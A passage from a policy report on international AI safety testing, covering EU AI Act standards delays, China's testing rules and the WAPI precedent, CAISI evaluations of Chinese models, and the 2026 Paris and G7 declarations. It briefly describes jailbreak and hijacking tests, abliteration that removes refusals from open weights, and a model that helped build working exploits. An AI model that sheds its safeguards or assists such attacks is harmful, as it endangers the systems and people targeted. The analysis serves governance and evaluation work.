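The Commission asked for the standards in 2023 and expected them by August 2025, but the date slipped to 2026 (Euronews, 2025). The newsletter adamleonsmith attributes the delay to a complex task, too few resources, and the need for agreement in an unusually large and diverse committee. Some requirements were also new, so the committee could not simply copy international standards.

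In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted emergency measures to finish the key standards by the last quarter of 2026. They asked for a small group of experts already active in the committee to complete the six most delayed drafts. They also allowed a draft to be published straight after a successful vote at the public enquiry stage, according to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*. prEN 18286, which covers how companies should manage the quality of their AI systems, was one of the first drafts to reach that stage. The measures save time, but they probably also give latecomers less influence, the disadvantage that Mattli and Büthe found for American firms.

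Even if CEN and CENELEC meet their deadline, the Commission still has to review the standards, so the presumption of compliance is unlikely to begin before 2027.

The delay has already changed the law. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's alert *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists the late standards as one reason why complying had become harder than expected. Lawmakers did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The duties for these models could go ahead without harmonised standards because the code was available.

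### What Article 39 offers partner countries

EU governments designate organisations called notified bodies to check products against EU law. Under Article 39 of the AI Act, an assessment body outside the EU can do the same work if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the EU's requirements or equivalent ones. With such an agreement, a Canadian laboratory could assess an AI system for a medical device, and the manufacturer could then sell the device in Europe without a second assessment.

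The 1998 US–EU agreement used the same basic idea. Article 39 does not itself create an agreement, and the failure of the 1998 agreement's electrical safety annex shows that a signed agreement can still fail.

The EU has reason to want foreign help with high-risk systems because its own assessment system is behind schedule. The July amendment lets bodies that already check other products, such as medical devices, assess some high-risk AI systems for 18 months under certain conditions.

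But Article 39 does not give AISI or CAISI a way to test frontier models for the EU, because notified bodies have no role in approving general-purpose models. Only the Commission supervises those models. It could consider an AISI report as evidence, but it would not have to accept the conclusions.

It could perhaps also appoint AISI's specialists as its own independent experts, since the July regulation's rules on choosing experts do not mention nationality. However, it must consider any contracts an expert had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, and AISI's voluntary arrangements with the developers it tests might weigh against appointing its specialists.

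### Does the Brussels effect apply?

Anu Bradford, the Columbia law professor who coined the term "Brussels effect", gives five conditions for it in her 2020 book of that name. The EU must have a large market, the capacity to regulate and strict rules. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily leave the EU, such as European consumers. And companies must find it impractical or too expensive to make a separate version for Europe.

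The EU clearly has a large enough market, with about 450 million people and many business customers. It only partly meets the next two conditions. Its legal powers are strong, but the AI Office is small and has not yet completed a case. The Act strictly requires developers to test their models but is much less strict about how they do it, so a company could follow the Act worldwide without adopting any particular test.

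The condition about targets holds for models on sale in the EU. A developer cannot escape the Act by moving its headquarters, because the Act also applies to companies in other countries that sell models in the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The condition may not hold for models that stay inside an American laboratory, as the dispute over research shows.

Running separate safety tests for Europe would make little sense, since the same model serves everyone, but companies can easily limit where they sell it. Weil, an American law firm, advises US developers who want to avoid the Act to write contracts that exclude use in the EU.

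Companies have often treated Europe differently. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, almost four months after the United States and Britain. In 2024 Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 let European companies and developers use the text-only models but not the ones that could process images. Both cases show that companies can treat Europe as a separate market, but they had more to do with data protection than with the AI Act's testing duties.

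A late European launch also makes European testing less useful to everyone else. If a developer releases a model in Europe four months after its American launch and replaces it two months later, an evaluation timed for the European launch would come two thirds of the way through the model's time on the American market. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic at first offered only to American organisations, may not have been on the European market at all.

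American pressure has not stopped enforcement so far. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The Commission's powers still took effect on schedule a year later, and officials used them first on American developers. The missing standards are enough to explain the postponement for high-risk systems, although it looks more like a retreat. A large fine or a ban would test the EU's resolve much more than a request for information.

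Bradford describes a second route, in which other governments copy EU law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the code might shape what people around the world expect of frontier developers. Laws in South Korea and Vietnam resemble the AI Act in treating AI as a product and regulating its safety, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026). The similarity is weak evidence of copying, because governments regulated stoves, cars and medicines this way long before the AI Act.

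## China and other countries outside the group

Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But China does not belong to the Network and had no part in writing its guide. In July 2026, Chinese models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Even if every Western developer adopted a shared test, it could therefore miss many of the models people use. Twenty years ago, China itself wrote a technical standard that it could not get other countries to accept.

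### A wireless standard that stayed at home

Early Wi-Fi networks were easy to break into because everyone on a network shared one short encryption key. The IEEE, the engineers' association behind the Wi-Fi standards, was working on a better method called 802.11i. China developed a rival, WAPI, and made it a national standard in May 2003. That November the government announced that all wireless network equipment made, imported or sold in China would have to comply with WAPI from 1 December. It later gave foreign companies until June 2004.

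Gao (2008), in *WAPI*, explains that foreign manufacturers objected because China treated the encryption algorithm as a state secret and licensed it only to selected Chinese companies. Gao counts eleven of these companies, while Cromer (2005), in *China's WAPI Policy*, counts two dozen. A foreign company had to work with one of them, often a competitor, and feared losing its own secrets. Intel announced that it had no plans to sell WAPI chips. Chinese computer makers were not ready either. Only Founder reported getting its WAPI products certified, and its access points were expensive and did not work with existing Wi-Fi equipment.

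In March 2004, three senior American officials wrote to two Chinese vice premiers that the plan set a dangerous precedent for using standards as trade barriers. In April, China agreed to suspend compulsory use of the standard indefinitely. In return, the United States promised to ease some restrictions on high-tech exports and to support China's bid for market economy status at the WTO.

China then asked ISO and the IEC to make WAPI an international standard. The United States denied visas to three of China's five representatives for a meeting in Florida, and the organisers of the next meeting took WAPI off the agenda. In the ballot that ended on 7 March 2006, 8 of 30 countries voted for WAPI and 24 of 31 voted for 802.11i. Some members objected that they could not check WAPI's secret algorithm for back doors. China blamed intense lobbying by the IEEE and appealed, but the result stood.

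Redmond Channel Partner's *China's Wireless Encryption Standard Rejected* (2006) reported that Chinese officials planned to keep promoting WAPI at home. The government had already told public bodies to prioritize Chinese wireless technology in their purchases. In 2009 regulators began approving phones with Wi-Fi only if they also supported WAPI. Manufacturers built in both, so WAPI reached many phones without replacing Wi-Fi.

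In the coordination game described earlier, a country with a very large market can insist on its own method. China's WAPI standard shows that this can fail when the rest of the world already uses something else. By the time of the vote, more than 200 million devices could use the rival 802.11i standard. Secrecy also hurt WAPI, and the United States may face the same objection if it asks other governments to trust its classified hacking benchmark.

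AI testing standards may not become a global norm without China's agreement, even though Wi-Fi did. A Chinese laptop that could not connect to foreign networks would have been hard to sell abroad, but an AI model works equally well whether or not it has passed a foreign test.

### How China tests its own models

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator if their service can influence public opinion. Both the Chinese rules and the EU's AI Act exempt research that does not reach the public, but the EU does not require companies to get its approval before a release.

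TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, sets out the tests. Its 2024 requirements list 31 risks, including subversion of the state, discrimination and privacy breaches. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When they test a sample of 1,000, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample of harmless ones. A national standard based on these requirements took effect in November 2025.

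TC260 has also published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which it revised in September 2025. The framework covers some of the dangers that the allied institutes study, such as AI helping people develop weapons and humans losing control of AI. But it is guidance and sets no passing scores for tests.

China's counterpart to the safety institutes is less clear. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, found no formal Chinese institute but named two similar bodies, the research institute CAICT and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In February 2025 the two bodies and several others formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents Chinese experts abroad. The association is a group of existing organisations, unlike AISI and CAISI, which are single government offices with their own testers.

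| What testers look at | In China | In the allied institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Pass marks for refusing harmful questions and answering harmless ones | The 2025 joint test of agents also counted both kinds of error, but had no pass mark |
| Politics | A model can fail for criticising the political system | CAISI treats agreement with Communist Party talking points as a flaw |
| Hacking | The developer Z.ai published its model's score on ExploitBench | AISI and CAISI use ExploitBench too |

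China and the allied governments could fairly easily share a method for testing refusals, although they would disagree about some of the questions. They cannot share a political test, because an answer that passes in Beijing may count as a fault in Washington. The CB Scheme for electrical products handles such conflicts by listing national differences separately, and an AI standard could do the same.

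Hacking tests used in China and the allied countries already overlap without any agreement. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, measures whether a model can turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the Chinese company Z.ai published its new model's score in August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners examined it. This resembles the early access for "trusted partners" in the American executive order. Although this was one company's decision about one model, it shows that a testing practice can reach China without a treaty.

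### What CAISI found

CAISI, which NIST now calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has tested Chinese models since 2025. Its first report compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on nearly all, and the DeepSeek models were far easier to hijack or jailbreak, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*.

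The table shows four later evaluations, the last of them a joint one with AISI.

| Model | Date of report | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind leading American ones |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the best American models |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Overall ability similar to an American model released six months earlier |
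| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Better at hacking than GLM-5.2, but well behind the best American models |

The DeepSeek V4 evaluation shows how CAISI estimates such a lag. CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks and fitted a statistical model originally developed for school exams. Each AI model gets an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds (10^(460/400)). It would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving. CAISI then looked for an older American model with a similar score and found GPT-5, which was eight months old.

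DeepSeek put its own lag at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The choice of benchmarks explains much of the disagreement. The two models were nearly level on three mathematics competitions, where DeepSeek V4 scored 96 or 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 between 96 and 100. On PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, DeepSeek scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, which makes it less likely that it picked the ones where DeepSeek did badly. But DeepSeek cannot rerun PortBench to check the result, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score, which was also low, from only a subset of the tasks.

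Measuring the lag in months can also hide changes in the performance gap. In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) interpret CAISI's results as showing that open models were falling further behind. If the best models improve faster than before, a follower that stays eight months behind will trail by more points each year.

CAISI is also not a neutral judge. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that its mandate includes assessing international AI competition and the adoption of foreign systems. Its political test adds to the problem. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7 per cent when asked in English. A buyer in Brazil might want to know this, but might also want to know how much American models repeat official American views.

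Even so, the reports do not look like propaganda. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the Chinese model. CAISI and UK AISI, which ran its own tests, both likened GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of Claude Opus 4.6, an American model from February 2026, although UK AISI did so only for its narrower tasks. Agreement between two allies would not convince Beijing, but it is good evidence against a simple error or a rigged test.

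Scores still vary between reports. CAISI's July report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench. About two weeks later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave it 24 per cent. The difference is small compared with the lead of Kimi K3, which scored 32 per cent, but under a strict pass mark of, say, 23 per cent, the two reports would have led to different verdicts on GLM-5.2.

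### Testing without permission

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running the model on its own servers, which did not require Z.ai's consent. AISI, by contrast, could not test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. Any government with enough computing power can test a Chinese open-weight model as CAISI did, including governments that American companies would never invite to a pre-release test. Such models are therefore the easiest for countries to test together.

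The advantage begins only once a model's weights are released. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released, and could run only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. They based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, so that estimate is less certain than their estimates for other models.

Once the weights are public, the developer cannot take them back. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious questions about hacking, but it did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved building a working attack. CAISI could publish this finding but could not make Z.ai change the model. Even a fix would have done little. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out that users can remove the safety controls from a downloaded copy.

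Faster testing would help defenders more than it would restrain developers. CAISI dated its GLM-5.2 report 22 days after the model's release. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish an assessment within 72 hours of each major release, according to the Chinese version of its report in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). A hospital or bank could use the extra weeks to repair its systems, although attackers could still download the model on the first day.

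Governments have more influence over the companies that use a model or host it for others, but they first have to find those companies. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track.

The Chinese government has the most direct influence over Chinese developers. In July, *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that Beijing was weighing the security risks of open weights against its technology strategy, and that analysts thought the rules might change soon. If China required hacking tests before a company could publish weights, that would affect these models more than any guide from the Network could. Even governments that distrust China therefore have a practical reason to involve it.

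### Three possible memberships

In 2024, before the Network's first meeting, Fort compared three groups that could write AI safety standards. Fort judged each on how quickly it could react (responsiveness), how widely others would accept its work (legitimacy), and how much technical knowledge it would have (expertise).

| Who writes the standards | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
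|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eleven signatories of the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for advanced models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All countries, through ISO and the IEC | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying how models work inside |

The argument for having the Seoul signatories set standards is that they could act quickly, since they are a small group with similar values and most had institutes or were planning them. Fort hoped that other countries would copy their standards, an "AISI effect" modelled on the Brussels effect. The Network is close to this arrangement. Its record supports Fort on expertise but less on speed, since the members took about twenty months from their first meeting to publish a guide to one kind of test. They have also not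 agreed on any safety threshold, the example of a standard that Fort thought suited them best.

A group that included both the United States and China would bring in the countries whose companies build most of the leading models. Fort thought common plans for responding to incidents could build trust between the two countries and give both a minimum level of safety. CSIS's *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance* makes a similar case for military AI. It cites US-Soviet agreements to reduce the risk of war, and suggests shared tests for AI in systems that warn of a nuclear attack. American policy is an obstacle, because the Trump administration's AI Action Plan aims to counter Chinese influence in standards bodies. However, Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* reports that Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss AI safety in autumn 2026.

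ISO and the IEC already have a joint AI committee. When Fort wrote, it had 39 participating countries, including China, India and Brazil, and had published 31 standards. Its main weakness is that ISO usually revises its standards only every five years. The WAPI dispute also suggests that having a vote does not guarantee legitimacy. China had a vote and still considered the process unfair, partly because some of its experts could not attend.

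Fort did not treat the three groups as alternatives. The Seoul countries could write a test quickly and then submit it to ISO and the IEC. This would probably work better for test methods than for thresholds, which set how much risk to accept. Other countries have the most reason to want to write the thresholds themselves, but they would receive them already written.

### Countries asked to adopt someone else's tests

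India and Brazil are not in the Network, although India issues certificates under the Common Criteria and announced an AI safety institute in January 2025. Kenya is a member, but other institutes ran the models in the joint exercises.

Governments outside the Network can object that its members ask them to adopt tests they did not shape. This objection concerns accuracy as well as fairness. The Network tested agents in Hindi and Telugu, two of India's main languages, without the Indian government's involvement, and the AI graders did especially badly in both. Neither of its two multilingual safety exercises used Portuguese, so a Brazilian institute that relied on the results would not know whether the models are safe in the language most Brazilians speak.

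Many countries use standards that others wrote. Australia adopted the European standard for household devices, and Bangladesh joined the Common Criteria as a member that accepts certificates issued by other countries. These standards were useful to them and left them some room to make their own decisions. An AI test could spread the same way if it is free and easy to adapt to local languages and laws.

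China now offers these countries another organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and eight more joined soon afterwards. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as independent. *Does AI Governance Need a “Circle of Friends”?* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, presents it as a response to calls from the Global South. Brazil and Kenya are founding members, but India has not joined.

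WAICO is not yet a rival source of tests. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) gives its three priorities as building skills in developing countries, matching suppliers of AI with users, and supporting the United Nations. WAICO may turn to standards later, since Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) attributes to it an ambition to lead on them. If most members lack the expertise to write tests, they could end up adopting Chinese ones, and the objection to the Network would apply to WAICO too. SESEC considers this an open question.

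Countries can join WAICO without committing to one side. Malaysia, Pakistan and Ethiopia are members and also belong to the Common Criteria arrangement. Brazil and India will have another chance to influence common rules if Britain pursues the AI compact it plans for the G20 in 2027. Kenya is the only country in both WAICO and the Network, so if the two recommend different tests, its officials will have to decide which results to trust.

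## The declarations of 2026: promises of a common evaluation framework

In 2026 the allied governments also made political promises about AI testing. The most detailed are in the Paris Declaration of 9 November, in which nine governments and nine companies agreed to establish a common framework for evaluating advanced models. They set no deadline and assigned nobody to write the framework, and the United States did not sign.

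### One paragraph at Evian

The G7 leaders met at Evian from 15 to 17 June, days after the American order that took Anthropic's best models offline. Their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) is mostly about trade, energy and economic imbalances. In its one paragraph on AI, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information and identify best practices "as appropriate", but neither request requires anyone to test a model.

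In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, Bitter (2026) says the leaders agreed to more, including "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. That phrase is not in the growth statement, and Bitter does not name the document it comes from.

The G7's digital ministers had come closer to the subject in May, when they backed a revised version of the Hiroshima reporting framework, through which developers voluntarily describe how they manage risks. France was to start discussions that would include the OECD and members of the Network, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*.

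On the summit's last day, the leaders had lunch with the heads of AI companies. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) counts this as only the second formal session between leaders and business representatives at a G7 summit. According to two people who spoke anonymously to CNBC, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international testing forum. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada said yes to the coalition but that the lunch produced no binding commitments.

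In the coordination game described earlier, an American-led coalition would probably settle on the American method, which would still suit the allies better than no agreement. But the allies can only adopt a method they are allowed to see, and President Trump had just ordered a classified benchmark. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026), a brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, recommended that the United States and its allies write standards together, and that Britain and the United States share their evaluation results with other countries. It also warned that allies remained sceptical of American intentions.

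The European leaders mostly asked to use American models rather than help test them. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, said at the lunch that it was in both sides' "mutual interest" for Europeans to be able to use the best models safely, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). She also praised American moves to make companies introduce powerful models responsibly, as iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, instead took the order against Anthropic as a reason to "build out and diversify", according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026).

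### What the Paris signatories promised

President Macron hosted the November meeting, which about 50 heads of government, executives and researchers attended, many by video. France published the outcome under the title of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The name "Paris Declaration" comes from the Dutch version, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories made four promises about testing:

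- They will establish a common framework for evaluation and risk management. It will build on existing frameworks and have the support of common technical standards, tools and methods.
- They will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format.
- They will create a shared repository open to the public. It "could" include red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and the results of stress tests.
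- They will ensure "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, with independent third-party evaluation.

The framework is to focus on dangerous misuse, such as hacking and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and on models that escape human control. The Network's July guide left out most of the tests relevant to these risks, including attempts to break safeguards and tests of agents. The signatories "recognize the role" the Network can play in making results comparable but do not ask it to do anything.

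The standard format is probably the most useful of the four promises, and the easiest to check. It could require every tester to report the prompts, text limits and counting methods that made the institutes' scores differ in the joint tests. The signatories still have to agree on how strict the format should be. The Canadian government signed, although its AI safety institute had recommended flexible report templates. The declaration also does not define "non-sensitive", so each signatory can decide what to withhold.

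A public repository suits code and methods better than test questions, because published answers could contaminate the training data of later models. The signatories could build on Inspect Evals, an existing British-backed collection.

"Strict compliance", the firmest-sounding promise, requires only what each government has set or recognised. Companies that sell advanced models in the EU already have to obey the AI Act. Britain has no comparable law, so a developer there may have little to comply with. But the word "recognized" might let governments widen what the promise covers. If Britain formally recognised the Network's guide as a safety standard, it could argue that nine companies had already promised to follow it.

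### What the developers can still refuse

The developers committed unconditionally to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. Their promise on outside testing is much weaker, because they will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

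Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 without prior testing by AISI shows how much discretion the declaration leaves to developers. If the declaration had been in force, Anthropic could have replied that early British access was not appropriate then, or that it conflicted with an existing arrangement to let American agencies test first. The British government could have complained, but it could not have cited a commitment that Anthropic had clearly broken.

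The promise on shutdowns is firmer. Developers will install mechanisms to stop models "within their control, including during training and internal use". This covers the research stage, where lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act applies. It does not cover copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded, because the developer no longer controls them. For open-weight models, developers only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove the safeguards, for instance through abliteration, which edits a model so that it stops refusing requests.

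The governments were cautious too. They committed to offer secure channels for whistleblowers, but they only "recognize" the need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage. On incident reporting, they see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

The declaration has no penalty for breaking a promise and no shared limit on acceptable risk. The French safety group CeSIA said that it "lacks teeth" (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Without a shared limit, two companies could publish the same result in the same format, and one could release its model while the other held back.

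### Who signed and who did not

The nine governments on the Dutch list are Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. The heads of seven of these companies had attended the Evian lunch. Only four of the governments (Britain, Canada, France and Japan) are members of the Network in their own right, so most of the institutes that would have to use a common framework belong to governments that have not endorsed it.

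The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has a slightly different list. It names six governments, leaving out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and ten companies, including Japan's Sakana AI, which the Dutch list omits. It also names four civil-society bodies, including LawZero, AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation. The French and Dutch versions list "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian one does not, which suggests officials were still editing the text on the day. The declaration remains open to new endorsements.

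Neither list includes the United States, the EU as a body, Google, Meta, xAI, China or any Chinese company. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, did take part in the discussions. The published lists include no reasons for the absences. Meta had refused to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025 because it saw legal uncertainty in it, but that code was tied to a binding law.

Google and Meta had joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in an AI safety accord with President Trump, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Les géants de la tech et Trump signent un accord*. Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA signent à la Maison-Blanche un accord "moral" d'autocontrôle* (2026) described this voluntary accord as a "moral" agreement on self-control. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the Paris text, but Google and Meta have not.

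### Britain's partnership with Canada and its plan for the G20

On 13 October, four weeks before the Paris meeting, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI safety that dates from May 2024. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments promise to collaborate on "interoperable standards", share evaluation methods regularly, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Interoperable standards only have to work together, so each country can keep its own.

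The partnership names Canada's AI Safety Institute and AISI as the institutes that will cooperate. It also provides for sending sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. This could help with the secrecy problem, because a finding too dangerous to publish could still reach another government. But the two governments aim only for standards that enable the "recognition" of good security practices, which is different from accepting each other's test results.

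Britain has a larger plan for its G20 presidency in 2027. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported on the day of the Paris meeting that London wanted to take international AI standards to that group. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

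The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Brazil and the EU, none of which signed the Paris Declaration. A compact they all accepted would have far more legitimacy. But it would be harder to write, since the G20 works by consensus and any large member could insist on weaker wording. China and the United States could probably both accept "independent checks" as long as each chose its own checkers.

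### The promises side by side

The table sorts each text's statements about testing. The entries for the Manchester Compact describe a plan, since governments have not yet negotiated the Compact.

| | Evian growth statement | UK–Canada partnership | Paris Declaration | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Method** | Best practices on cybersecurity, to be identified | Interoperable standards, to be developed | A common framework, standards and tools, to be established | Undecided |
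| **Tester** | Nobody | The two institutes, if they coordinate evaluations | Qualified independent evaluators, "where appropriate" | Independent checkers, not yet defined |
| **Acceptance of results** | No promise | Recognition of practices, not results | Findings in a comparable format, but no duty to accept them | Undecided |
| **Consequence of a bad result** | None | None | Only what national standards require | Undecided |
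| **Deadline** | None | None | None | Britain's presidency in 2027 |
| **Body responsible** | Finance ministers, central banks and the cyber expert group | AISI and the Canadian AI Safety Institute | None | Britain, as G20 president |

The row on acceptance shows why these texts would save developers little repeated work. Even if the Paris signatories kept every promise, AISI and Japan's institute could each insist on testing the same model, though they would find it easier to understand each other's reports. The Common Criteria members went further in 1998 by agreeing to accept one another's certificates, but they already had a shared rulebook and working laboratories.

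### Did companies keep the promises they made in Seoul?

The Paris signatories cite the Frontier AI Safety Commitments as part of the groundwork for their declaration. Sixteen companies made them at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework setting out what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the levels they had set.

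In March 2025 METR, an independent evaluator, counted published frameworks from twelve of the twenty companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs before the summit, so the commitments can explain at most nine. Several of the nine, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published in the days before the deadline. This is fairly good evidence that the deadline worked, because companies acting entirely for their own reasons would be unlikely to choose the same fortnight.

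Five of the nine companies that signed in Paris had also signed in Seoul. Of those five, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI were among METR's twelve, and Mistral was not.

A published framework may still have little substance. xAI released a draft in February 2025, promised a final version within three months and delivered it in August. That same month, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments, because it had published details of Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety tests only weeks after releasing the model in March. Google maintained that it was keeping them. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute, and the Seoul text also used the phrase "as appropriate" about outside evaluations. Whether a company had tested a model properly therefore remained a matter of opinion, even though anyone could count the published frameworks.

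The governments that wanted more detailed promises in 2026 got them in the Paris text, but fewer leading developers backed it than had backed the Seoul commitments. Google, Meta and xAI signed in Seoul, as did the Chinese developer Z.ai, then called Zhipu. None of the four is on the Paris lists.

### First step or substitute?

Supporters of declarations can point to several that led to something firmer. The Network grew out of a statement that governments signed in Seoul, and held its first meeting six months later. Britain's guidelines for household devices were voluntary in 2018, and three of them became law in 2024. The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul have a close counterpart in the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. In each case the early text was useful partly because it gave officials something written to build on later.

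The opposing worry is that governments will treat a declaration as a reason to put off legislation. Britain offers some evidence for this. In December 2026 Business Quarter reported that Burnham had indicated that international principles should come before the dedicated British AI bill a parliamentary committee had called for in September. AISI would then have no legal power to demand models until at least the end of the G20 talks. Burnham's government might have delayed the bill anyway, and the EU's powers over general-purpose models took effect despite years of voluntary commitments. But British ministers can now cite the negotiations when asked why AISI still relies on goodwill.

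Whether a declaration is useful or empty seems to depend more on whether someone has to produce a particular document by a particular date than on how strongly it is worded. The Seoul companies had to, and most of them did. The Paris signatories could add a similar requirement without reopening their text. Britain coordinates the Network and has signed the declaration, so it could ask the members to draft the standard reporting format before the 2027 G20 summit. The nine companies would then have to use it or explain why they had not.

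## A proposal to enforce shared standards through market access

The declarations of 2026 contain no penalty for a country that ignores them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) had proposed one. An international body would certify countries, and member countries would refuse AI products from any country without a certificate. They might also refuse to sell it advanced chips. No government has adopted the plan, but aviation and banking regulators have used similar methods for decades.

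### From a standard to a trade ban

The plan covers civilian models that are capable enough to endanger public safety, and leaves out those that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services. It has five steps:

1. **Standard.** A new International AI Organization (IAIO) writes minimum standards together with national regulators and companies.
2. **National law.** Each country puts the standards into its own law. In the authors' example, the law requires licences for large models, for the companies that train them and for big data centres. A model would need one if its training took more than about 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The developer or an outside evaluator would test it for risks.
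3. **Audit.** The IAIO checks whether the country has passed such a law and whether its regulator can enforce it.
4. **Certificate.** The country receives the certificate. Companies and models do not get one.
5. **Trade consequence.** Members ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and can stop exporting chips and other inputs to them.

Certifying countries is partly a way to protect secrets. An American regulator would examine an American developer's model, and the international auditors would examine only the regulator. A small country that could not afford its own inspectors could ask the IAIO to inspect its companies.

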